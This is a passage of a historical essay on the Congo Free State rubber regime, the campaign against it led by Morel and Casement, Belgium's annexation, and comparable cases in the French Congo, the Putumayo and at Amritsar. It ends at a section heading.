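Leopold put his own money into the colony and had nearly run out by about 1890. The Berlin agreement barred him from taxing imports, so he turned to the rainforest's wild rubber vines for income. From 1891 he claimed all "vacant" land for the State. Villagers kept little more than their houses and fields, and the claim eventually covered about 800,000 of the territory's 900,000 square miles. The State also ruled that people without money must pay their taxes in labour. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, explains that these two rules turned much of the country into one huge plantation.

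The State worked some districts itself and leased others to concession companies, usually keeping half of each company's shares. Roes quotes the historian Robert Harms on how Abir, the most notorious company, ran its territory. Abir's agents listed the men in each village and demanded four kilograms of dry rubber from every man each fortnight. Armed African guards called sentries, many of them former slaves, lived off the villagers and flogged, imprisoned or shot men who fell behind. Company men also held women and children hostage until the rubber came in. Each post had about eighty riflemen to send against villages that resisted, and the State could bring in more soldiers by steamer.

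Officers often required soldiers to bring back a severed hand for each person they killed, to prove that they had not wasted the cartridge. Soldiers who had used cartridges for hunting sometimes cut hands from living people to account for them.

The Congo had no equivalent of Trotha's order. Plasman and Thewissen, in *The Three Lives of the Casement Report*, treat the atrocities as an indirect result of Leopold's economic policy. But his government rewarded agents for bringing in more rubber and kept demanding higher output. In January 1904, even after the government had issued rules limiting forced labour, a senior official in Brussels wrote to the governor-general that revenue should keep rising. Roes warns against blaming everything on one greedy king. Slave and ivory raiders had terrorised parts of the region before the State arrived, and the State's agents copied and extended their methods.

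Historians cannot say how many people died, because no reliable count exists for the years before the 1920s. Some of the larger estimates depend on a population figure from the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, which his critics consider fanciful. Roes describes a dispute between two groups of historians. One thinks the Congo lost about half its people, which would mean millions of deaths. Adam Hochschild's popular history *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) puts the loss at about ten million. The other thinks the evidence is too poor to support any total, and stresses that sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people. Roes agrees that a firm total is impossible but objects to treating the epidemics as separate from the regime, which exhausted and underfed people and spread infection along its transport routes.

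Even an accurate figure for the population loss would not give the number of deaths, because births fell and many people fled. In 1900 the governor of the French Congo said that Abir had driven 30,000 people across the river into his territory.

### The early witnesses

George Washington Williams, a Black American historian and Baptist minister, visited the Congo in 1890. That July he wrote an open letter to Leopold, accusing the State of cheating chiefs out of their land, kidnapping women, forcing people to work and trading in slaves. Belgian newspapers attacked his character, and he died in England the following year. *The Congo Reform Association and the beginning of Transnational Humanitarianism, 1904-1913* (Clay, 2019) traces the reform movement back to this letter, but no organisation took up Williams's charges while he was alive.

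Missionaries knew the rubber districts better than other outsiders, but speaking out was risky. One wrote that he did not fear for himself, but that officers might take revenge on the people he worked with. E. V. Sjöblom, a Swedish Baptist, publicly described the sentries anyway. According to Dilke, a senior official had threatened to charge Sjöblom with telling people not to bring in rubber, an offence that carried five years in prison.

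In 1899 William Sheppard, a Black American Presbyterian, entered the camp of the Zappo-Zaps, a people the State used to collect tribute. He counted 81 severed hands drying over a fire, and the Zappo-Zaps' leader told him a State officer had sent the group. The State held an inquiry but punished no Belgian.

By then the Aborigines' Protection Society was campaigning in Britain, and Dilke had raised the subject in the Commons in 1897. Leopold had promised reforms when British newspapers criticised him in 1895, and the next year he appointed a commission of missionaries to protect the inhabitants. William Morrison, a colleague of Sheppard's, complained to the commission about soldiers who hunted men through the forest for a week or more and led them away roped by the neck. The commission replied only that the law now allowed forced labour.

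### Morel's shipping figures

E. D. Morel, a clerk for the Liverpool shipping line that carried the Congo's cargo, noticed that the ships came back full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying guns, chains and explosives, with almost nothing for the people who gathered the rubber. The State did not pay them in money either. If they had been selling their rubber freely, the ships should have brought them cloth, tools and other goods of roughly equal value, so Morel concluded that somebody was forcing them to work.

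His argument was powerful because it relied on trade records rather than missionaries' testimony. Herbert Samuel, a Liberal MP, told the Commons in 1903 that the Congo exported goods worth £2 million a year out of a total trade of nearly £3 million. Its imports were therefore worth less than £1 million, including everything the State and the companies bought for themselves.

But trade figures couldn't show who had been flogged or shot, and the State replied that the rubber was a tax and that it even paid something for the work. Morel needed witnesses to show what happened to people who didn't pay the tax.

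### The Commons resolution and Casement's journey

According to Hansard (1903), a minister told the Commons in March 1903 that British consuls had reported cruelty in the Congo but that the government was not considering action. On 20 May Samuel moved a resolution and described the sentries, the severed hands, and a company that had paid a 470 per cent dividend in 1900. Sir John Gorst, a Conservative, compared the Congo with Spanish America, where kings had tried to protect the inhabitants and failed because the colonists wanted wealth too badly.

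Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, agreed to consult the other powers. He asked Samuel to remove the words accusing the Free State of having "constantly violated" its promises, because he thought the House should not condemn a friendly government without an inquiry. Samuel did so, and the Commons passed the resolution without a vote. The Spectator (1903) found the result not very satisfactory.

At the end of June 1903, ministers were still deciding how to word their message to the other powers (Hansard, 1903). They sent it on 8 August. In it the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, repeated the allegation that the State's forced labour differed "only in name from slavery" (*Dispatch of Lord Lansdowne to the signatories of the Berlin Act*, 1903). The other governments showed little interest. France could hardly object to concession companies, because it had given them much of its own Congo.

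The debate had a more useful result in Africa. A minister had admitted that Britain's only consular post in the Free State was on the coast, where the consul could learn little about the interior. The Foreign Office urged the consul, Irish-born Roger Casement, to go inland as soon as possible. He left the port of Matadi on 5 June and hired a steamer from American missionaries so that he would not depend on the State for transport. He spent three weeks at a lake in Leopold's private domain and five days at an Abir station.

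The British government published Casement's report in February 1904. He wrote with restraint, praising the State's railway and buildings, and thought sleeping sickness and emigration had helped empty the villages. He also set out what people had told him about the taxes, the hostages and the killings. The Foreign Office replaced the names of people and places with letters, which annoyed Casement because it made the testimony less convincing.

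One of Casement's cases was weak. A boy named Epondo, who had lost a hand, said a sentry had cut it off, and Casement handed the sentry over to the authorities. Leopold's commissioners later decided that the sentry had not done it. Belgian newspapers blamed the injury on a hunting accident and used the case to discredit Casement's other evidence.

Casement's *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904) also includes a letter from Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain. In January 1903 Cromer travelled along a stretch of the Nile where the Free State held the west bank and Britain controlled the east bank and the islands. He saw many villages on the British side and none on the other. He concluded that people had fled because soldiers plundered them. Cromer was a British official on a hurried trip, not a neutral observer, but what he saw fits other reports of people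 leaving the Free State.

### The Congo Reform Association

Casement met Morel soon after returning to Europe, and they founded the Congo Reform Association in March 1904. Morel ran it because Casement was still a government official. According to the Dublin Review of Books' *Too Dark Altogether* (2018), its early success depended on the evangelical and Methodist churches, particularly missionaries trained by the family of Harry Grattan Guinness. Speakers projected photographs for audiences of hundreds, sometimes thousands, in prayer halls across England.

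Alice Seeley Harris, a missionary in Abir's territory, took the best-known photographs. In one, a man named Nsala sits looking at the severed hand and foot of his small daughter, whom Abir's sentries had killed. In a 1905 satire, Mark Twain had Leopold complain that the Kodak was the only witness he had been unable to bribe. Leopold's defenders could still dispute who had cut off a hand, often blaming African custom, but they could not say that the missionaries had invented the mutilations.

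American campaigners, including Morrison and the future sociologist Robert Park, formed their own association in 1904. Clay finds that it had less money and worse organisation than the British one but more political influence, partly because business interests did not shape its campaign. It was also lucky that a New York newspaper published documents in December 1906 showing that Leopold had hired a lawyer, Henry Kowalsky, to lobby for him in Washington. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had chaired the hearings on the Philippines, then introduced a resolution supporting action on the Congo.

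### "Britain does the same"

Leopold dismissed the charges as lies and thought Britain wanted his colony. He encouraged the creation of a federation to defend Belgian interests abroad. Its journal, *La Vérité sur le Congo* (The Truth about the Congo), printed texts supplied by his administration. His supporters sent books to members of parliament. Morel's former employer Sir Alfred Jones, who was also Leopold's consul in Liverpool, paid for investigations by people who claimed to be neutral. One of them, the Irish peer Lord Mountmorres, blamed greedy companies for the abuses and said the State governed humanely, although the State took half of many companies' profits.

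The Congo government answered Lansdowne in a September 1903 note, which the British printed alongside Casement's report. The government pointed out that British protests had grown as the colony's exports rose from 10 million francs in 1895 to 50 million in 1902. It said that no one owed more than forty hours' work a month, though according to Roes the State did not decree that limit until November. It also claimed that the sentries no longer existed, at about the time Casement was handing one over to the authorities.

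The note's claims about Britain's own conduct were better supported. British colonies taxed Africans' huts, and Joseph Chamberlain had told the Commons that "we have to teach them to work". In Sierra Leone, courts had convicted British police of flogging and plundering people. In northern Nigeria, British troops had just killed 700 people in a single action, including the sultan and most of his chiefs. Britain was fighting another war in Somaliland, and according to the note, the only regret anyone had expressed about it in the Commons concerned the expense.

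Much of this was true, and few of the people who attended the lantern lectures protested about Nigeria. But it did not excuse the Congo system, which was harsher than a hut tax. A man who owed a hut tax could often choose how to earn the money, while Abir decided what each man had to gather and let nobody else buy it.

Most of the Belgian press defended the king. The liberal *L'Indépendance Belge* called his work in Africa unequalled in colonial history and asked readers to consider the mental state of exhausted officers before condemning them. *Le Soir* interviewed a State official who said that perfect order reigned in the Congo. Of the four papers that Plasman and Thewissen studied, only the socialist *Le Peuple* took Casement's side. The liberal politician Georges Lorand complained that no one could discuss the Congo without being accused of treason or of conspiring with Liverpool merchants.

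### Leopold's own Commission of Inquiry

The Congo government replied to Casement's report in March 1904 and offered to hold its own inquiry. The British Foreign Office wanted it to include foreigners, and Leopold sent a Belgian, an Italian and a Swiss. Casement and Morel expected little from them, because all three had some connection with the king. The commissioners took evidence in the Congo from October 1904 to February 1905.

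Many Congolese people came to testify. Lontulu, a chief from Abir's territory, laid 110 twigs in front of the commissioners, one for each of his people who had died for rubber. *Le Peuple* later printed testimony from other witnesses, who said that sentries beat them constantly and raped or carried off their wives while the men were in the forest. Agents had imprisoned women and children, many of whom died in captivity or just after their release. The witnesses risked more than any campaigner in Europe, because the commissioners would soon go home and leave them with the men they had accused.

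Hezekiah Shanu, a businessman from Lagos who lived in the colony's capital, secretly helped Morel obtain records from the trial of a company agent accused of killing more than a hundred people. When officials found out, they ordered State employees to stop doing business with him. This ruined him, and he killed himself in 1905.

The commissioners confirmed the abuses, including hostage-taking, floggings and killings by sentries. They also cited the climate and the pressure for results, which made the white agents look less culpable. The State published their report in its official bulletin in the autumn of 1905 but held back the witnesses' testimony. Few Belgians read the bulletin, and the country was celebrating 75 years of independence that year. Politicians praised Leopold's genius, knowing that Congo money was paying for grand new buildings in Belgium.

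The commission's report still did Leopold more damage in Belgium than Casement's had, because his defenders could hardly accuse his own commissioners of working for Liverpool merchants. In 1906, books by Félicien Cattier, a liberal professor, and Arthur Vermeersch, a Jesuit, brought the findings to a wider public. Both men belonged to political camps that had supported the king. Vermeersch's book gave Catholics reason to think the accusations were more than a Protestant attack on their missions.

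### Why Belgium took over

Belgium had been legally free to annex the Congo since 1901, but most of its politicians had never wanted a colony. They worried about the cost and about Belgium's neutrality. In February 1906 the socialist leader Emile Vandervelde reopened the question of annexation in parliament, using Cattier's book and the commissioners' report. Speakers rarely mentioned Casement or Morel, who were still distrusted in Belgium.

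Pressure from abroad gave Belgian ministers a reason to annex the Congo quickly. Sir Edward Grey, who became Britain's foreign secretary in December 1905, wanted Belgium to take over and reform the colony, and the American government supported him. Grey said in 1908 that no foreign question had moved Britain so strongly for at least thirty years. Belgians who thought Britain wanted the Congo for itself also had reason to favour annexation, because a Belgian colony would be harder for another power to take than a discredited king's private estate.

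Leopold negotiated hard. A treaty of November 1907 would have let a foundation he controlled keep a vast domain of its own within the colony. So many members of parliament objected that the government made him give this up in March 1908, but Belgium paid a high price:

- It took on the Free State's debts, of about 110 million francs.
- It agreed to spend 45.5 million francs on finishing the king's building projects in Belgium.
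- It granted him another 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices on behalf of the Congo.

The last sum, meant as an expression of thanks, was to come from the colony's revenue, so the Congolese would help to pay it. The Chamber of Representatives approved the treaty in August 1908 by 83 votes to 54, and Belgium took over on 15 November. Courts in the Congo had convicted some lower-ranking agents, but neither Leopold nor the directors of the companies ever stood trial. The king had most of the Free State's archives burned before the transfer.

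### How much the campaign achieved

The historian William Roger Louis thought that Casement's report and the Association he helped found contributed greatly to Leopold's downfall. Jules Marchal, a Belgian diplomat who became a historian of the Congo, replied that the king had nothing to fear from a Belgian public with little interest in the colony. Plasman and Thewissen find that Belgian newspapers debated the report passionately, which is evidence against Marchal's view, but most did so to reject it.

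Casement's report probably mattered in Belgium mainly because it led Leopold to appoint his commissioners, which he would have had little reason to do without the report and the Commons debate. The commissioners' findings gave Cattier and Vermeersch much of the evidence they had that a Belgian Catholic could accept.

Dean Pavlakis, who has studied the British movement in detail, thinks it made a material difference. Clay finds that the campaigners had only limited influence on British and American policy. Roes thinks continued international pressure played a significant part in the annexation, though Vincent Viaene, whom he cites, gives more weight to a colonial lobby within Belgium. Clay seems right about the early years, when British ministers did as little as they could. But by 1908 Grey was refusing to recognise the annexation without evidence of reform, and it is hard to see why he would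 have done that without a campaign at home.

In some districts the violence had already fallen before the annexation, as the wild rubber ran out.

### Who paid for the campaign, and how it saw Africans

Leopold's defenders said that Liverpool merchants were behind the movement, and they were partly right about its funding. Its most important backers were John Holt, a Liverpool trader, and William Cadbury, the chocolate manufacturer. Holt wanted to trade in places the concession companies had closed to him. Cadbury's firm was buying cocoa from the Portuguese island of São Tomé, where the workers were effectively slaves. Clay argues that some supporters used the movement to distract attention from their own business practices or to attack shipping rivals, and that the donors' interests often prevailed over humanitarian principles.

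These motives are little reason to doubt the charges, since Leopold's own commissioners confirmed the most important ones. But the motives probably affected what the Association asked for. Morel made the sensible argument, which also suited Holt, that if Africans owned what the forest produced and could sell it to competing merchants, nobody could force them to gather it for almost nothing.

A more serious criticism comes from Lösing (2020), who argues in *A 'Crisis of Whiteness' in the 'Heart of Darkness'* that racism ran through the whole movement, and that much of its purpose was to restore white people's belief in their own civilisation. At a lunch in Morel's honour in 1911, the novelist Arthur Conan Doyle said that Morel had given such people back their faith in words like "progress" and "Christianity". Samuel had assured the Commons that he was not one of those "short-sighted philanthropists"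 who wanted equal treatment for Africans in every respect. Morel himself later led a racist campaign against the African soldiers whom France stationed in Germany after the First World War.

Lösing is persuasive about the campaigners' attitudes, which help explain why they asked for a better colonial ruler and not for independence. But the British public held much the same views about Africans in Nigeria and Somaliland and hardly protested about either place, so racism cannot explain why the Congo attracted so much attention. Part of the explanation is that missionaries supplied evidence, the promises made at Berlin had been broken, and the culprit was foreign.

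The British public was pressing another country's king, so it did not have to give up a profitable trade, as it had in 1807, or criticise its own soldiers during a war, as Emily Hobhouse had asked it to do. Jeering crowds did not surround Morel's meetings in these years. But British voters had no direct power over Leopold. They had to persuade their own government to press Belgium's, and British ministers were wary of offending a small country that might turn to Germany for support. Leopold's closest equivalent to a home public was the Belgians, because he relied on Belgium for officers and loans. Most of them supported him until his own commissioners reported.

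### Atrocities as ammunition between rival powers

Rivalry between states helped the campaign by giving the British government reasons to collect and publish evidence against the Free State. It also made that evidence easier to dismiss, since Belgians could treat every British report as an attempt to take the colony. The evidence lost much of its remaining influence in Belgium when relations between the powers changed.

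Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, and Britain went to war on Belgium's side. Casement sought German help for an Irish rising, and the British hanged him for treason in August 1916. Belgian newspapers called him a German agent who had invented the legend of the severed hands. *Le Soir* reported that British newspapers regretted having listened to him. His treason did not discredit his account of what he saw in 1903, which the king's commissioners had confirmed.

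Britain also used a report on colonial atrocities against Germany. In 1918, after South African troops had conquered German South West Africa, the British authorities published a Blue Book with sworn statements from Herero and Nama survivors, which helped them argue that Germany should not get its colonies back. Much of the evidence was sound, but Britain had shown little interest in collecting it before the war. German officials replied with a book about British atrocities. In 1926, the white settlers' assembly in South West Africa voted to have copies of the Blue Book destroyed because the settlers wanted to put their old quarrels behind them.

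## What changed in the rubber regions, 1905–1914

When Belgium took over the Congo in November 1908, the rubber company Abir had already lost control of its territory. Harms (1975), in *The end of red rubber*, argues that the company's system had broken down by 1906 because it had exhausted the rubber, and that attempted reforms had been ineffective. Most writers before him had credited English and Belgian reformers. If Harms is right, the worst abuses in Abir's territory would probably have ended even without a campaign.

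### How the quotas destroyed the vines

Bicycle tyres, hoses and machine parts created the demand for rubber. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rubber, Africa*, the Congo Free State and the French Congo were among Africa's five largest producers.

Most of the Congo's rubber came from wild vines. A collector could make small cuts in a vine and come back later, but he got more rubber that day by cutting it down, which killed it. Abir's quota stayed the same however far he had to walk, so he had little reason to spare a vine. Where traders bought rubber freely, a collector could stop when the price no longer justified the walk, but under a quota men kept searching, sometimes for weeks at a time, and lived on leaves, berries and roots. People who worked for another company, the Compagnie du Lomami, called the weight they lost because of the tax *wando wo limolo*.

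Harms used a collection of colonial documents at the University of Wisconsin that other researchers had not studied. He found that Abir's methods, which were meant to raise output constantly, exhausted the rubber in one area after another until the depleted areas joined together and production plummeted. The State took over running the concession in 1906, and output figures suggest that the other companies' territories followed a similar course.

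The price of rubber cannot explain this collapse, because rubber was still selling for 13.5 francs a kilogram in Antwerp. The world price peaked in the spring of 1910, at more than 12 shillings a pound. By then British planters in Ceylon and Malaya had planted large areas with *Hevea*, a Brazilian tree that produces rubber for years if workers tap its bark carefully. As these trees matured, their rubber flooded the market, and by the end of 1913 the price was below three shillings. Harms dates the end of the African boom to that year. Asian rubber also ruined the plantations in German East Africa, whose trees produced poorer latex.

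Harms says Abir's system failed when serious debate in Europe was just beginning. That is true of the Belgian parliament, but the House of Commons had debated the Congo in 1903, and Leopold's commissioners had visited Abir's territory before output collapsed. The dates don't rule out an effect from outside pressure. Harms has better evidence in his finding that the reforms achieved little while there was still rubber to collect. Villagers also helped break the system by fighting back, killing or wounding well over a hundred of Abir's sentries in 1905.

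### The Aruwimi district

Van Oost and Henriet studied what happened next in the Aruwimi district, which was about twice the size of Belgium and bordered Abir's old territory. They read the district commissioner's monthly reports, officials' personal files, and scattered government papers, including doctors' reports. Officials wrote almost all of these records, so incidents that worried them are better documented than an ordinary week at a company's trading post.

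Recorded rubber tax receipts fell from 183,645 kilograms in 1907 to an average of about 109,000 in 1908 and 1909, 78,623 in 1910 and 12,600 in 1911. They fell partly because of the loss of the vines and partly because the government stopped collecting the tax in some areas, beginning in 1909 with those next to the former Abir concession.

Leopold's government began changing the rules before it gave up the colony. Decrees of June 1906 forbade the companies' African guards to carry firearms and let people pay their taxes in money, though few had any. They also distinguished between "police operations", in which soldiers could shoot only in self-defence, and "military operations", in which they could attack. Officials had to get permission for either kind and report what they did. The colonial charter of October 1908 banned forced labour for private companies and set up a commission to protect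 the inhabitants. In March 1910 the Belgian government began to end the rubber tax one zone at a time, and the tax ended in the last zone, at least in law, on 1 July 1912.

The Compagnie du Lomami often ignored these rules. In 1908 it had 43 commercial agents, more than the state had officials in the whole district. Its agents took armed men round the villages to demand rubber. In March 1908 people at Bolanda killed an agent named Weinhagen after his escort attacked them, and the governor-general withdrew the escort permits of Weinhagen's colleagues. That August another agent lost the right to carry a gun because he had sent out armed workers unsupervised. But in 1912 an agent named Duvieusart shot a villager, Ifulufulu, in the wrist and chest because Ifulufulu's shouting had woken him.

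### The killings at Lokilo

State officials could be even more violent. In April 1910 the district commissioner, Lund, ordered a military operation against five villages around the police post at Lokilo, in the Lomami concession. He thought the villagers were plotting to attack the post. He travelled there and took command of a hundred soldiers. One officer later recalled being told to "kill as many natives as you can". A soldier named Getu testified that when a sergeant said he had not killed anyone yet, Lund ordered him to go into the forest the next morning and do so. The soldiers killed 167 men, women and children in two weeks. Three days after they finished, King Albert, Leopold's successor, said in a speech in Belgium that colonisers no longer behaved as they had in the past.

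Lund told his officers to leave their misconduct out of their reports, but his superiors noticed the inconsistencies. The governor-general ordered an investigation, and an inspector whose job was to enforce the 1906 decrees questioned witnesses in the summer of 1911. By then the colonial minister, Jules Renkin, had read about another operation in the district in 1910, which killed 258 people. He called it "a veritable hunt for people".

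When officials in Brussels questioned him in April 1911, Lund said that he had conducted the operation correctly and that there had been no other way. His superiors criticised him for attacking without trying a police operation first, and they thought the false reports were an attempt to deceive the government. The deaths of women and children also worried them, because British consuls were touring the colony and Belgian socialists were looking for abuses.

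Lund had been replaced as commissioner by June 1911. Nobody prosecuted him or his officers after they reached Europe, possibly because a trial would have caused a public scandal. Van Oost and Henriet do not follow Lund's later career. His successor, Henrotin, told an official who had mistreated villagers that the sight of a soldier's fez was a nightmare to them and that he should try to win their trust.

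The ministry was equally discreet about Joseph Dandoy, whom it sent to supervise the three state posts in the Lomami concession. He was accused of abducting a girl of about twelve and of sexually abusing soldiers' wives. The colony's courts acquitted him, and the government appealed and lost. It removed him from the service in 1914, but his record said he had left because of illness.

Fear of scandal made senior officials investigate abuses and then keep quiet about them. A district commissioner who ordered a massacre now risked an inquiry but had little reason to fear prison.

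### Why Britain waited until 1913

Britain refused to recognise Belgium's annexation of the Congo for nearly five years. *The British Attitude Towards the Congo Question* (Echenberg, 1964) shows that this left Britain almost alone, since Germany recognised the annexation in January 1909 and the United States dealt with the new authorities without insisting on formalities. In June 1909 Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Belgian government that its forced labour was "indistinguishable from slavery".

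Grey was more cautious in public. In May 1909 he told the Commons that a rash policy on the Congo could cause a serious European crisis. Morel called this a "temporary loss of nerve" and wanted Britain to threaten to occupy Boma, the colony's capital. Morel later claimed that about 250 Liberal members of parliament had privately promised him that year that they would vote against their own government if Grey did not insist on reform. If this is even roughly true, Grey had a strong political reason to hold out for reform.

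In its first colonial budget, Belgium counted on as much income from rubber as before and gave the Congo no subsidy. Renkin then announced in October 1909 that he would end the rubber tax in three stages. The plan did not cover the concession companies, which held about two-fifths of the territory. Morel objected that Belgium was treating people's right to trade as a favour it could withdraw. About 10,000 people filled the Albert Hall in London that November to hear the plan criticised, but *The Times* thought Belgium deserved a chance.

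The British consuls' reports gradually changed the argument. In May 1911 Consul Mackie wrote that in areas already open to free trade, apart from a few isolated acts of cruelty, "nothing of the nature of systematic abuse could be detected". But he and another consul, Campbell, found that officials in the Aruwimi and Uele districts, where the tax was to continue until 1912, were speeding up rubber production and forcing people to devastate the forests. Renkin said he had too few trained officials to reform every district at once. Campbell and the British minister in Brussels suspected that he also wanted the money.

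By August 1912 Morel thought his Association had achieved its two main aims. Belgium had decided the year before to end the rubber monopolies of Abir and two other large companies by 1913, and had assured Britain that the reforms were permanent. In their next reports from Aruwimi and Uele, which arrived that winter, the consuls said taxes were no longer excessive. In March 1913 the Association told Grey that the Congo had "undergone an immense change for the better", though companies still dominated about a sixth of it. The Association dissolved itself a few days before Britain recognised the annexation that June.

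Morel's 1919 verdict of "no change whatsoever" seems to refer to the transfer itself and the months after it, when he said some of the worst reports had appeared. It is probably not a retraction, although it sounds like one.

The historian Mary Thomas argued in 1953 that Britain finally granted recognition because it wanted Belgium's friendship in case of war with Germany. Echenberg replies that Morel no longer opposed recognition by 1913, and that in 1912 the Foreign Office had told the French ambassador it would wait until reform covered the whole colony. He seems right that the campaign caused the delay. His confidence that reform caused the improvement is harder to accept, because he wrote before Harms showed how quickly the rubber ran out. A consul who saw fewer people collecting rubber could not easily tell whether they had stopped because the law had changed or because the vines were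 gone.

### What the campaign changed

The loss of the vines eventually ended forced rubber collection, but at first it made the work harder and possibly more violent. Van Oost and Henriet suspect conditions may have worsened in the first years of Belgian rule, when collectors had to go deeper into the forest to meet their obligations. In May 1908 villagers near Isangi, in the same district, took up shields and spears and told an officer they would never collect rubber again. Their resistance gave the government another reason to change the system.

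Van Oost and Henriet also stress that Belgium ended Leopold's practices only after the wild rubber had almost disappeared and cheaper rubber had displaced it in the market. They are right about the final stage in 1912, but Renkin announced his plan in October 1909, when the price was still rising towards its peak. A government interested only in revenue would probably have kept the tax a little longer everywhere, as Renkin did in the last zone. The campaign probably brought the end of the tax forward by a year or more in the zones opened first, though it helped that the government had much less rubber left to lose.

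The campaign's effect is clearest where someone in the Congo could use the new rules. In 1912 British consuls complained about agents of the Compagnie du Lomami, and the authorities arrested five of them. It is hard to imagine these arrests if Britain had not still been deciding whether to recognise the colony. Officials also had to explain killings in writing, which must have restrained some officials, though others learned to write false reports.

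*Business Responsibility, Human Rights, and the Vertical Integration of Multinational Corporations*, a conference paper, argues that the US Rubber Company and other American firms acquired concessions in the Congo partly to protect their reputations, and that this helped to improve working conditions. Leopold was courting American investors in 1906, when the rubber was already running out, so the firms' influence is hard to separate from the general decline.

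Forced labour continued. The Compagnie du Lomami moved into plantations and mining, where it used other kinds of coercion. Inhabitants also still needed an official's permission to leave the chiefdom the government had assigned them to.

### The French Congo

The French Congo, across the river, had similar rubber companies, but its government suppressed the evidence. *The Politics of Atrocity* (2018) recounts that in February 1905 the *Petit Parisien*, which sold 1.5 million copies a day, reported a mysterious arrest. Readers soon learned that two officials, Georges Toqué and Fernand Gaud, were accused of killing an African prisoner with dynamite on Bastille Day in 1903. A court in Brazzaville sentenced each to five years in prison.

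The government sent Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, the explorer who had claimed the territory for France, to investigate. He found that the abuse went far beyond two cruel men. Officials had taken women and children hostage to make villages pay their taxes in rubber, and more than forty hostages had died in a locked building at Bangui. Brazza fell ill and died on the way home in September 1905. The government gave him a state funeral, and a committee at the colonial ministry wrote a report from his papers.

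The ministry printed ten copies of the Brazza report. According to Guibert (2026), in *Le rapport Brazza*, nine went into a safe and the minister kept the tenth. Francis de Pressensé, president of the League of the Rights of Man, a French civil liberties group, wrote to the prime minister and received no answer. The historian Catherine Coquery-Vidrovitch found the report in the 1960s while preparing her thesis. Guibert says people knew it existed and had only to look for it. A French publisher published it in 2014.

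French ministers were at first unsure whether they would survive the scandal, but *The Politics of Atrocity* concludes that the scandal eventually strengthened existing arguments for colonialism. The British government put far less pressure on France than on Belgium, because France was its new partner against Germany. Morel even suspected that French influence explained the Foreign Office's caution about Leopold.

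France curbed the companies' monopolies in 1910, but Van Oost and Henriet report that this had little effect in practice. One large company was still forcing people to collect rubber when the novelist André Gide visited in 1925. Forced collection could therefore survive the price collapse of 1913 where a company kept its monopoly and paid people almost nothing. This makes the Belgian decision to end the tax and the monopolies look more important than Harms's argument might suggest. The comparison is imperfect because the French companies had less money and fewer armed men than Abir, and may have left more vines alive.

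### The Putumayo

Campaigners in Britain had a more direct target in the Peruvian Amazon Company. Julio César Arana, a Peruvian rubber trader, had registered it in London in 1907 and recruited British directors. It collected rubber near the Putumayo river, in a part of the Amazon that both Peru and Colombia claimed. Its managers, who earned commission on the rubber, flogged, starved and killed the Huitoto, Bora and other peoples to force them to gather it.

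In 1909 the London magazine *Truth* published the story of Walter Hardenburg, an American engineer whom the company's men had held prisoner. The company had also recruited about 200 Barbadians as overseers, and because they were British subjects, the Foreign Office had a reason to investigate. It sent Casement in 1910. He interviewed about thirty of the Barbadians, and several admitted flogging or killing people on their managers' orders. He estimated that at least 30,000 people had died in about twelve years, from violence or deliberate starvation. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

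The British government held back Casement's report until July 1912, hoping that Peru would act first. A Peruvian judge had issued more than 200 arrest warrants in 1911, but the police caught only a few of the wanted men. Most of the managers fled, and those who went to jail escaped or were released. In Britain a select committee questioned Arana and the directors, none of whom stood trial. The committee concluded in 1913 that Arana had known about the crimes and that his British colleagues had been negligent but had not broken the criminal law.

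The inquiry was only one cause of the company's collapse. The company was short of money and the price of rubber was falling when its shareholders put it into voluntary liquidation in 1911, with Arana in charge. During the select committee's hearings, a judge removed him and ordered the company wound up by the court. Without the scandal, new investors might have rescued it, or Arana might have kept control of what remained.

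British and American consuls who toured the Putumayo in 1912 found fewer atrocities, but people were still forced to work. Casement's visit had led the company to dismiss some of the worst managers. Falling rubber prices also made it less profitable to drive people into the forest for wild rubber, and many of those who had once gathered it had died or fled.

Arana went home, kept his business in the region and later became a senator. British investors and courts could pressure him because he wanted to raise money in London. Once the company was gone, he had much less reason to care what people there thought of him.

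## Inquiries at the end of empire, in Amritsar, Kenya and Algeria

Arana and most of his managers were foreigners, so British MPs risked little by condemning them. In 1920 Parliament had to judge a British general, Reginald Dyer, whose troops had killed hundreds of unarmed people in the Indian city of Amritsar.

The unrest began with the Rowlatt Act of March 1919, which let the government of India imprison people without trial. On 10 April officials in Amritsar arrested two popular leaders of the protests against the act, and troops shot at a crowd that demanded their release. Rioters killed five Europeans and badly beat a missionary, Marcella Sherwood. On the morning of 13 April Dyer, who had arrived two nights earlier, marched through part of the city announcing that he would break up any gathering by force.

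Thousands of people gathered that afternoon in Jallianwala Bagh, a walled open space with a few narrow exits. Some had come to protest, while others were villagers in town for a festival who may never have heard the announcement. Dyer led in 50 riflemen and ordered them to fire without warning. According to a despatch from the India Office (1920), the soldiers fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes, until their ammunition was nearly gone, and Dyer left without arranging help for the wounded. He wrote that he had wanted to produce a "sufficient moral effect" throughout the Punjab, the surrounding province. Six days later he ordered Indians to crawl along the street where rioters had attacked Sherwood.

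Officials first reported about 200 deaths. The official inquiry settled on 379, including 41 boys and a baby. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, held its own inquiry and estimated about 1,000. The true number is probably well above 379, because officials did not ask families to name the dead until July, and many people were afraid to admit that a relative had been at a banned meeting.

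### Eight months to become a scandal

The full story did not come out until December, although Britain had had a telegraph line to India for nearly fifty years. Hansard's *Punjab Disturbances* records that Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, received daily telegrams about the disturbances until mid-May. But the early reports were misleading. According to a letter in The Spectator's *Amritsar* (1920), a peer said that the government of India had at first been led to believe that 50 people had died. Officials in the Punjab also censored newspapers and kept out journalists and lawyers.

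Sir Michael O'Dwyer, who had governed the Punjab at the time, met Montagu in London on 30 June. India's Legislative Council debated the shooting at length in September, and the record reached Montagu's office in November. Yet on 16 December, after newspapers had printed Dyer's own evidence, Montagu told the Commons that he had had no details. An MP who supported Dyer replied that O'Dwyer claimed to have told Montagu everything in June (Hansard (1920)). Dyer's friends wanted to show that Montagu had accepted the shooting until the public objected. Montagu had at least promised an inquiry in May. But he admitted that officials had published their early casualty figures before he met O'Dwyer, so he had known enough to press for more.

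### The Hunter Committee

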